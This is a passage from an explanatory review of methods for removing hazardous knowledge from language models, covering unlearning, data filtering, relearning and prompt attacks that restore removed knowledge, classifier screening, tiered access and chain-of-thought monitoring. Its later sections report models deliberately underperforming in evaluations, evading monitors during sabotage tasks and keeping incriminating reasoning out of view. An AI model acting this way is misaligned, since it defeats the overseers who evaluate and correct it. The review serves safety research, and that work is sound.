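# Limits of removing knowledge from language models that can reason, search and learn from prompts

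## What knowledge removal does, and where else a model gets knowledge

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a language model without certain knowledge. A language model is a program that developers train to predict text. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Much of the training text comes from the open web and the scientific literature, so some of it could help a person build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually respond by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model answers anyway. Removal aims to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge to disclose, however the request is worded.

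Researchers disagree about how much removing knowledge achieves. Some would focus on controlling how people use a model, whatever it has memorised. Others would still remove facts, as one safeguard among several, and a third group would target skills, such as finding the fault in a failed experiment. Much of the disagreement arises because not all of a model's answers come from memory.

### Four sources of an answer

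*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the harmless example of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. A model may answer "1948" from its weights, because the date occurred in its training text. It may also find the date in the prompt, if the user has pasted in a short history of the organisation. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model uses information or examples in the prompt and its weights do not change. A model connected to a search engine or a document store can retrieve the same history itself.

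The last source is inference. A model that has lost the organisation's founding date but still knows that it marked its 75th anniversary in 2023 can work out that it was founded in 1948. Inferring a removed fact from facts the model still has is called rederivation, and a retrieved page or pasted document can supply further premises for it. Knowledge removal changes only the weights, so it can hinder inference by removing premises stored there, but it doesn't affect the prompt or the search engine.

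### Filtering the data and changing the model

Developers can keep knowledge out of the weights by data filtering, which means removing documents from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. Because training sets run to hundreds of millions of documents, the filter has to use little compute per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) flagged about one document in twelve by searching for words on a blocklist. One version of the filter then passed part of the flagged text to a small classifier for a further check. The developer has to decide what to filter before training the model, and has to retrain it to correct a mistake.

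Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer assembles a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set, so that the model becomes less likely to produce that text. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) traces unlearning to privacy schemes that let people withdraw their data from a trained model. Those schemes aimed at exact unlearning, which produces a model indistinguishable from one never trained on that data. The obvious method is to retrain without the data, but this is so expensive for a large model that researchers turned to inexact methods. Data filtering meets the exact standard from the start if the filter catches every relevant document.

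Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is one of the most studied inexact methods. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token, or word fragment, as text passes through its layers. RMU picks one layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed. It then fine-tunes the model to make the following sum small:

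average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation for token t in the model being modified, h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, and c and α are settings the developer chooses. The first term drives activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot process properly. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this steering lowers the model's confidence in each next token, so that it produces wrong or nonsensical answers.

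Circuit breaking extends the same idea from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) drops the random target. Its method compares the activations that harmful text produces in the original and modified models, and penalises any similarity in direction until the two are at right angles. A retain term again protects ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the disruption term and gradually shifts to equal weight on both. To bypass the model's refusals, the researchers often deleted the harmful request from a training example and kept only the harmful reply. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, the average success rate of a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. This figure measures only the model's output, so it does not show what remains in the weights.

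### How researchers measure hazardous knowledge

Most of this research relies on one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to test factual and technical knowledge that an attacker might need. The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. Its questions instead cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the hazardous information, and reviewers removed anything they judged sensitive.

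Li and colleagues treat a low score as more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks knowledge that misuse would require. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it recalls into a working sequence of steps. RMU did well at lowering scores. It cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The damage was mostly in neighbouring subjects, with the model losing much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

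The multiple-choice format makes these scores hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model with no relevant knowledge could score well above the 25% expected by chance. A fall from 64% to 46% might therefore mean that the knowledge is gone. A score close to 25% may indicate that a method has disrupted how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general, including its ability to exploit clues in the options. Near-chance accuracy is thus weak evidence that a method has erased facts without damaging anything else.

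### Suppression and removal

A model can fail a question because the answer is no longer in its weights, or because something suppresses an answer that is still there. Li and colleagues looked for suppression in a model treated with RMU. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers off the model's activations, and the probes did barely better than chance. An automated jailbreak that broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Yet they conceded that RMU, which alters just three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it erases it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of the model's internals, supports that view. RMU floods the activations with "junk" when hazardous topics come up, and removing the junk restored a significant part of the knowledge, though not all of it.

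Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, a method has removed a fact if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the fact been different. This means the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can measure that directly in a large model, so they devised a test that approximates it. They take facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five parts. They apply an unlearning method to all five, fine-tune the resulting model on four, and question it about the fifth. Because the fine-tuning contains nothing about the fifth part, if accuracy on it recovers, the facts were still in the weights after unlearning.

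In 2024 they ran this test on Llama 3 8B with RMU, a variant of gradient ascent, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the main training run on general text, accuracy on the held-out part returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. On a set of twentieth-century dates, RMU left most of the facts recoverable even when applied aggressively enough to cut accuracy on the material meant to be kept to 25%.

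The results were different for invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on made-up names with random birth years and then tried to remove that knowledge. Their first list contained some names twice, with different birthdays, and unlearning appeared to fail on it. On the corrected list, recovery fell below 35% for the gradient-ascent variant and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the list reached at most 31.2% after the same recovery fine-tuning, so the two successful methods seem to have left little of this knowledge in the model. Knowledge added late by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. This was only one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about any unlearning method tested only on invented facts.

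Recovery tests can overstate or understate how much knowledge remains in a model. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give the model substantial new information, so that new learning looks like recovered knowledge. Retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the others guards against this if the facts are independent, which is easier to ensure for random birthdays than for questions about virology. But an unlearning method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass this test with all the facts still in place.

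Later studies confirm that the older methods are weak, and their attacks often take less effort. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, revived hazardous output by fine-tuning on public medical articles. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes that unlearning can create neurons that suppress the output of a fact while the fact remains in the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before a relearning attack allowed the most forgotten knowledge to return after it. With RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the forgotten material rose about 28 percentage points from near chance. Gradient ascent had damaged the same model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, and the attack raised this to 55% while also restoring some of the forgotten material.

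The newest methods resist retraining better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the retraining test on WMDP's cyber questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, but retraining raised it back to 54.6%. They think the score rebounds because existing methods mainly change a model's activations along the few directions where activations vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Their own method confines the change to the many directions with less variation. Adding it to RMU alone barely helped (53.9% after retraining), but the best combination with two other techniques scored 31.6% after retraining and left general knowledge nearly intact. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also claims to prevent recovery on the biology questions.

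Such claims depend on how hard the attacker tried. Deeb and Roger defeated RepNoise, an earlier method built to resist fine-tuning, by searching more widely over learning rates and training lengths. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by comparing unlearned models with a model retrained without the data. Gradient ascent and a related method ended up far from the retrained model, while methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour were roughly twice as close or better. However, part of this evidence comes from a benchmark of fictitious facts, and unlearning may look more successful on such material than it is.

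### Who the safeguard faces

Whether suppression is good enough depends on a person's access to the model. Someone using a hosted model can only send and receive text, and the company hosting it can screen both, close accounts and withdraw the model. Against this user, suppression may work almost as well as removal. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods using prompts alone. It found RMU robust, but with another method, ELM, padding the question with Hindi text brought accuracy back to 57.3%. Deeb and Roger, however, cite hand-crafted jailbreaks that succeeded against RMU. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning with hosted models in mind, suggesting that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

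An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall it, and anyone with the weights can run the fine-tuning that undoes suppression. The difference between suppressing a fact and removing it therefore matters most for open-weight models.

Uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of success above what it would be without the model, also depends on what that person already knows. A novice may not know which facts matter, where to find them or whether an answer is right, and relies on the model for all of this. An expert already has most of the facts, can supply documents and can catch errors, so they gain less from the model's memory than from its help with analysis or a difficult technical problem. Developers' warnings have often concerned novices. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections for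 Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training, as O'Brien and colleagues recount. Open weights make it hard to separate the two groups, because an expert who undoes a safeguard can publish the altered model for novices to download.

Removal is perfect if the model's weights hold no trace of the chosen facts and fine-tuning on other material cannot bring them back. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even perfect removal would not keep a model from using those facts, because they can return through the prompt. A search tool might fetch them, and a capable model might work them out from the knowledge it retains.

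## The case for controlling use instead of memory

A developer who removes hazardous knowledge from a model usually wants to stop people from using the model for a hazardous purpose. Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that removing the knowledge does not prevent that use. They set aside unlearning for privacy and consider a developer who wants a model to be unable to do something, such as help with a weapon. They argue that this developer will need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, however good the unlearning is.

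### Axioms and theorems

In this argument, knowledge is anything available to the model, whatever its source. It consists of axioms, which are basic facts and assumptions, and theorems, which the model derives by combining axioms. A toy example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

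Suppose the developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept completely. The model loses one theorem but keeps every axiom from which it follows, because it needs ears, eyes and tails to recognise cats, and size and stripes to recognise zebras. Deleting those axioms too would damage its reasoning about animals the developer does not want to forbid. A user can therefore write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and their definition also covers knowledge that the model never learned.

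They also state the claim in symbols. Let M be the original model, X̂ the forbidden knowledge, and M̂ the model after unlearning X̂. Then some prompt exists for which

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

In words, the unlearned model with the right prompt gives about the same answers on the forbidden material as the original model does without that prompt. The notation is loose because X̂ stands for both the data to be removed and the questions about it, but the meaning is clear enough.

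Neither a better unlearning method nor data filtering would solve this problem. No method can remove more than exact unlearning does, and even a model never trained on the word "tiger" still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so the user's definition works on it too. The argument therefore does not depend on the weaknesses of RMU or on what fine-tuning can recover, though imperfect methods make the user's task easier.

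The same problem arises with hazardous knowledge. A developer may want a model to answer school chemistry questions but give no help with explosives. Deleting every mention of a weapon from the training data leaves the chemistry in place, and a user can describe the weapon instead of naming it.

Shumailov and colleagues offer a conceptual argument without experiments, so they do not measure how close "≈" is for any real model or hazard. They assume strong in-context learning, which they call ubiquitous, though they grant that models cannot solve every task perfectly from a description. Experiments can test this assumption by giving a model the missing documents or by checking whether it deduces removed facts from those it retains.

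### What the user has to supply

Ununlearning looks easy in the tiger example because the model lacks only one short sentence. In general, the prompt has to supply whatever the developer removed and the model cannot work out from what is left. A line of text may be enough to restore a definition, but if the developer removed the research literature of a whole field, the user may have to find and paste in much of it. The formula implies that a suitable prompt exists, but not how long it is or who could write it. A developer can make the prompt longer by removing more axioms, but the more it removes, the less useful the model becomes to legitimate users.

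The people most able to write a prompt that restores the removed knowledge may need the model least. Novices often cannot supply the missing definition, and experts already know it. If everyone were either a novice or an expert, ununlearning would be a much smaller threat than the argument implies.

Many people have most or all of the instructions for something dangerous but still need help to follow them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who has obtained a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source but does not fully understand it. A model that explains the difficult points makes the recipe easier to carry out, even though the user supplied all the hazardous text. The paper also describes someone who knows nearly everything required and gets the one missing detail, innocuous on its own, from the model.

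Bogen and colleagues leave open whether such help would substantially lower the barrier for non-experts, since a good web search might have turned up similar information. Their examples show that ununlearning is most worrying when the user can find the right document but has trouble using it. Removal is more effective against a user who does not know what to look for, at least if the model has no search tool to find it.

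### Removing information and suppressing outputs

The same paper makes a wider argument, addressed to policymakers as well as researchers. It has more than thirty authors from machine learning, law and policy, five of whom also wrote the ununlearning paper, so the two papers are not independent. It distinguishes two goals that people now call "unlearning". One is to remove the influence of particular training data from the weights, most reliably by retraining without it. The other, output suppression, is to keep certain content from reaching the user. Methods include training the model further and placing filters around it, which leaves its weights unchanged.

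Removing knowledge from a model and controlling its use are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A filter leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. Sometimes, though, the law only requires hiding the information. In 2019 the European Union's top court ruled that Google should hide certain results from searchers in the relevant countries, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

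Deleting data does not control what a model produces. A model that never saw a particular phone number might still generate it from what it knows about phone numbers. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because its training set included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Since the mouse was in those photographs, the example mainly shows how hard it is to find every trace of what one wants to remove, rather than what a model can infer. A closer parallel to ununlearning is a hypothetical case in which a developer has removed a person's records. A user types in a few facts about that person, and the model combines them with patterns learned from similar people to infer the person's state of health.

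For safety, the main difficulty is deciding what to remove. Bogen and colleagues accept that a developer can identify some dangerous items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. More often the danger lies in combinations of material that is harmless or useful by itself. They note that a school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, although a formula is a long way from a finished substance. Removing the curriculum would remove far too much, which is the same problem that arises with shared axioms.

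They conclude that output suppression is often what people actually want from unlearning. That seems right for misuse of a hosted model, where a hazardous fact does no harm if it never reaches a user. But they also argue that people can use a harmless answer in a harmful project, which is a problem for filters too. They compare language models to personal computers, noting that nobody has managed to build a computer that can do everything except one forbidden thing. A filter that examines only text cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack, which is a reason to check who the user is.

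### Screening and tiered access

Controlling use means screening prompts and replies, more or less strictly depending on who is asking. The screening usually relies on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Unlike changes to the weights, classifiers can examine the same prompt that would bring removed knowledge back. As Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter has to be able to recognise whatever it blocks, so the system as a whole keeps some knowledge of the subject even if the main model has none.

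Developers relied more on these methods in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's tighter protections for Claude Opus 4 took effect in May 2025, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced stronger baseline safeguards for all users and a trial of special access for defensive security work. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

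Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It said both used the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead and the user is notified.

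Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights", and its launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, calls them the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic judges that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company may have filtered hazardous material from the training data, but the protections that distinguish the public version from the restricted one are entirely outside the weights. Li and colleagues' proposal would instead have given public and restricted users different weights.

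Keeping the safeguards outside the weights makes mistakes easier to correct. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic defended the broad classifier by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, and Forkast reported that about 85% fewer harmless biology questions were diverted. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic made this change without retraining Fable, which it would have had to do to correct a mistake in data filtering.

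OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, shows how detailed the tiers have become. According to OpenAI, ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Users approved for the Blue tier meet fewer refusals when they do defensive work such as analysing malware or checking patches. The Red tier adds specialised cyber models and allows authorised attacks on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for Blue access, and only organisations can apply for Red. More capable models require a higher tier of approval. For example, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red approval does so on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Approved users keep the standard safeguards until they switch on the looser setting.

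Most of the evidence that screening works comes from the companies themselves. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. An unnamed external partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful one-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Longer exchanges are a harder test, and the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial. Anthropic also published a test in which the classifiers stopped all progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. The company thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them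 before anyone uses them at scale.

### Limits of screening

Shumailov and colleagues concede that filtering is also imperfect. Whether a request is dangerous depends on its context, and pieces of information that look harmless separately can be harmful together. They cite earlier work suggesting that this fundamentally limits what a filter can detect, so better classifiers may reduce the problem without eliminating it. Refusals can also leak information, because a model that declines one request and answers a similar one gives the user a hint about which is dangerous.

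A company can partly answer this objection by looking at more than one request at a time. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers lose some privacy as a result, and the company still cannot see what the same person asked another company's model. Defenders of screening can also point out that removal has the same weakness, since a developer leaves in the model the harmless facts from which the removed knowledge can be derived. Unlike removal, a screening system can sometimes detect someone combining those facts.

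Screening also gets in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people using the model to write code or summarise contracts. For biologists at the time of launch, the share must have been far higher. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers also met high refusal rates across the leading models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its screening could block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with Fable 5.1 in its System Card, although that model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

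Tiered access helps approved professionals, but someone has to decide whom to approve. In June 2026 the US government took part in that decision. Matt O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their launch to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Both companies later widened access. The episode shows that tiered access can shut out many legitimate users at short notice, for reasons largely unrelated to what they asked the models.

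Vetting is also only a rough guide to what people will do. An approved user may have bad intentions or lose control of an account, which is presumably why OpenAI asks individuals for a physical key. The checks have to be done outside the model, because models are unreliable at identifying their users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

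All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model cannot carry its own system-level guardrails. A business that builds a product on one can add filters, but someone who downloads the weights to do harm will leave them out and faces no identity check. Anthropic also worries that competitors could train models on Claude's answers and release similar capabilities without the safeguards. It uses classifiers to detect this too, but they can protect only the models it hosts.

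Shumailov and colleagues also warn about openly released models, since anyone running one on their own computer can put removed knowledge back into the prompt. But the filtering the researchers recommend can't replace removal for these models. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights can only leave knowledge out of them, make their built-in safeguards harder to undo, or not publish.

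## The case for removing facts as one safeguard among several

Researchers who want to remove hazardous facts from models concede that a user can supply a removed fact in the prompt, and that hosted models still need refusals, filters and identity checks. They claim only that some facts are hard for a model to recover without help, and that a model lacking those facts does less damage when its other safeguards fail.

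### Which facts are hard to recover

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger (2024) sorts information by how easily a model could recover it after removal. He published the essay alongside the retraining test he designed with Deeb.

He considers some information "very hard to rediscover from scratch", such as in biology, especially virology. This is probably because many biological facts come from experiments. A model with general knowledge of cells and viruses may still be unable to deduce how a particular strain behaved in a particular study.

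A capable model could probably rediscover other information if it had enough time to think. Roger's examples include known jailbreaks, persuasion strategies and classes of software vulnerability. Anyone who understands how programs handle memory already knows much of what they need to predict how programs fail. Roger thinks removing such information is still very likely to help, as long as someone does basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. He would make an exception for models that need the knowledge for their work, such as those that defend networks.

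According to Roger, removing facts does not prevent people from misusing knowledge the model is allowed to have. A model that helps students with capture-the-flag contests, in which they break into practice systems, can help a criminal with the same techniques. Roger suspects that nothing solves this problem, because it is so hard to tell whether a user's intentions are legitimate. Removal also cannot stop a model from rediscovering a fact or relearning it from the prompt, so developers need some other protection against that, such as monitoring.

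Roger expects the range of facts that models can relearn or rediscover to "expand as AIs become more powerful". His 2024 sorting rests on judgement rather than experiment, and some of the boundaries may have moved since. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra has presumably read about known kinds of flaw, so this does not prove that it could rediscover them without that knowledge, but it does make removal a doubtful safeguard for cybersecurity. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, thinks aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models improve, and he worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

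### When refusals and filters fail

A jailbreak that gets past both refusals and classifiers gives the attacker access to whatever the weights contain. If the model never learned the facts, it may comply but cannot supply them from memory. On the concern that models make weapons easier to build because they have memorised how, Roger writes that "removing the memorized facts would remove this misuse concern". Removal also still works if someone steals a hosted model's weights, whereas the thief can run the model without the company's classifiers.

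O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models against two kinds of prompt attack. One put 16 sample questions with their answers at the start of the prompt, and the other used an automated search to find text that would draw out the right answer. Filtering improved resistance to both, most clearly when the researchers scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare the options and exploit clues. Circuit breaking resisted the sample questions better than filtering did, but filtering did better on average against the automated search. Models with both safeguards withstood the sample questions, which is some of the best direct evidence for combining methods.

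A second safeguard can, in theory, greatly reduce risk. Suppose, for illustration, that classifiers miss one dangerous request in 100 and that removing facts leaves the model unable to help with three-quarters of dangerous requests. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, one dangerous request in 400 succeeds. They are probably related, though, because a person skilled enough to evade a classifier is also more likely to find documents containing the removed facts and paste them into the prompt.

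Perfect controls around a model would make removal unnecessary, as critics can also point out, because controls that stopped the model from using a hazardous document it found online would also stop it from repeating one it had memorised. But O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to reduce successful attacks without eliminating them, so removal still matters for the attacks that get through.

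Filtering cannot replace refusal training, however. Two earlier groups found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered models given the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would explain why filtering worked for biology but not for behaviour. A model can show a tendency, such as abusiveness or willingness to help with a crime, without any precise knowledge. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so a filter is more likely to keep it out.

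### Declining to help and being unable to help

Refusal training lets a developer claim that a model declines to help with a weapon, while removing facts can support the stronger claim that the model is unable to help. Testers check refusals by trying many prompts, and a new jailbreak can overturn their result at any time. To check inability, they can train the model to comply and then measure how well it performs, which makes the result much less vulnerable to new jailbreaks.

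The distinction matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues, following earlier researchers, argue that if many kinds of tampering fail to bring out a harmful ability, the model probably lacks the internal mechanisms for it. Their filtered models withstood a far greater amount of hostile fine-tuning than models with earlier safeguards, which gives such a case some support. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that failed attacks establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a better attack may exist.

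OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Researchers simulated an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a large computing budget. For the biological test, they trained the model to browse the web and to learn from human experts' data, so they were testing more than its memory. The model still did not reach the level of biological, chemical or cyber capability that OpenAI calls High. OpenAI had filtered the training data, but this result alone cannot separate the effect of the filter from the ordinary limits of a 2025 model.

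Developers often cannot make the same claim for newer models. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) assumes that even its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, could give someone with only basic technical training substantial help with a known chemical or biological weapon. The company relies on automated filters to detect and block attempts to get that help. Anything Anthropic removed from the training data was not enough to rule out this ability.

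To claim that a model is unable to do something, developers must also have removed the relevant knowledge rather than suppressed it. Roger describes the unlearning techniques he tested as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal". He saw more promise in filtering, in future methods for reversing memorisation, and in teaching a model false facts so that it cannot tell which of its beliefs to trust. O'Brien and colleagues tested the last idea by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write misleading versions of biology documents, which they mixed into the final stage of training. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. This may be because the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. Roger also warns that invented facts could mislead ordinary users.

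### Sensitive knowledge for trusted users

Some users need the knowledge that a developer would like to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only when answering a trusted user. If a vetted virologist asked a question, the system would find the relevant papers and add them to the prompt. Everyone else would get the same model without the database. This design serves legitimate users through the model's ability to learn from documents, which is also what makes removal so easy to undo.

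Under Anthropic's tiered access, a member of the public who defeats the safeguards reaches the same weights as an approved user. If documents were kept in a separate database for approved users, that person would still have to find them elsewhere. The company could also add or withdraw papers without retraining the model. But O'Brien and colleagues only sketch the idea, and they intend it for hosted models. The database would depend on vetting users, and an untrusted user could still paste in documents.

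Another way to serve both groups is to store the sensitive knowledge in a removable part of the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method for doing this called GRAM, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted versions with and without advanced virology would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the largest scale.

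GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but only the virology module changes, so knowledge of virology collects there. After training, the developer can delete the module or keep it for a trusted laboratory. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, because each module can be kept or deleted.

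In experiments with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, deleting a GRAM module removed the ability about as well as filtering the data out of training, without hurting general performance. A small amount of fine-tuning was about as ineffective at restoring the knowledge as it was after filtering. The researchers tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM matched filtering at each. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also notes that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

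### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Supporters of removal also argue that it makes misuse easier to notice. A model can state a hazardous fact at once if it remembers it, but needs a longer series of steps to rederive it. Current reasoning models write out much of their working before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text and stop the model partway. Removal can therefore be useful even if the model can still rederive the fact, as long as it does so in text the monitor can read.

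Stopping suspicious runs can fail because a user can keep trying until one escapes notice, through luck or because the model happens to word its reasoning innocuously. If the developer also trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Stopping runs without training on the verdicts doesn't create this pressure to hide.

A more serious objection is that the chain of thought may become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits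 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

OpenAI notes that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text. It infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Rederiving a difficult fact should need a lot of reasoning, so monitoring may still catch the longest derivations, but it is less likely to catch a fact the model can reach in a step or two. The artificial set-up of the tests is only partly reassuring, because a person seeking a hazardous fact can also tell the model to keep its reasoning vague.

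Anthropic's tests suggest how much monitors depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. In these tests, models tried to secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Sabotage is a different problem from rederivation, but a monitor looking for rederivation would depend on readable reasoning at least as much.

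Future designs could hide more of that reasoning. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. The argument fails anyway for open-weight models, because a private user can run them without the monitor.

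### What developers say they filter

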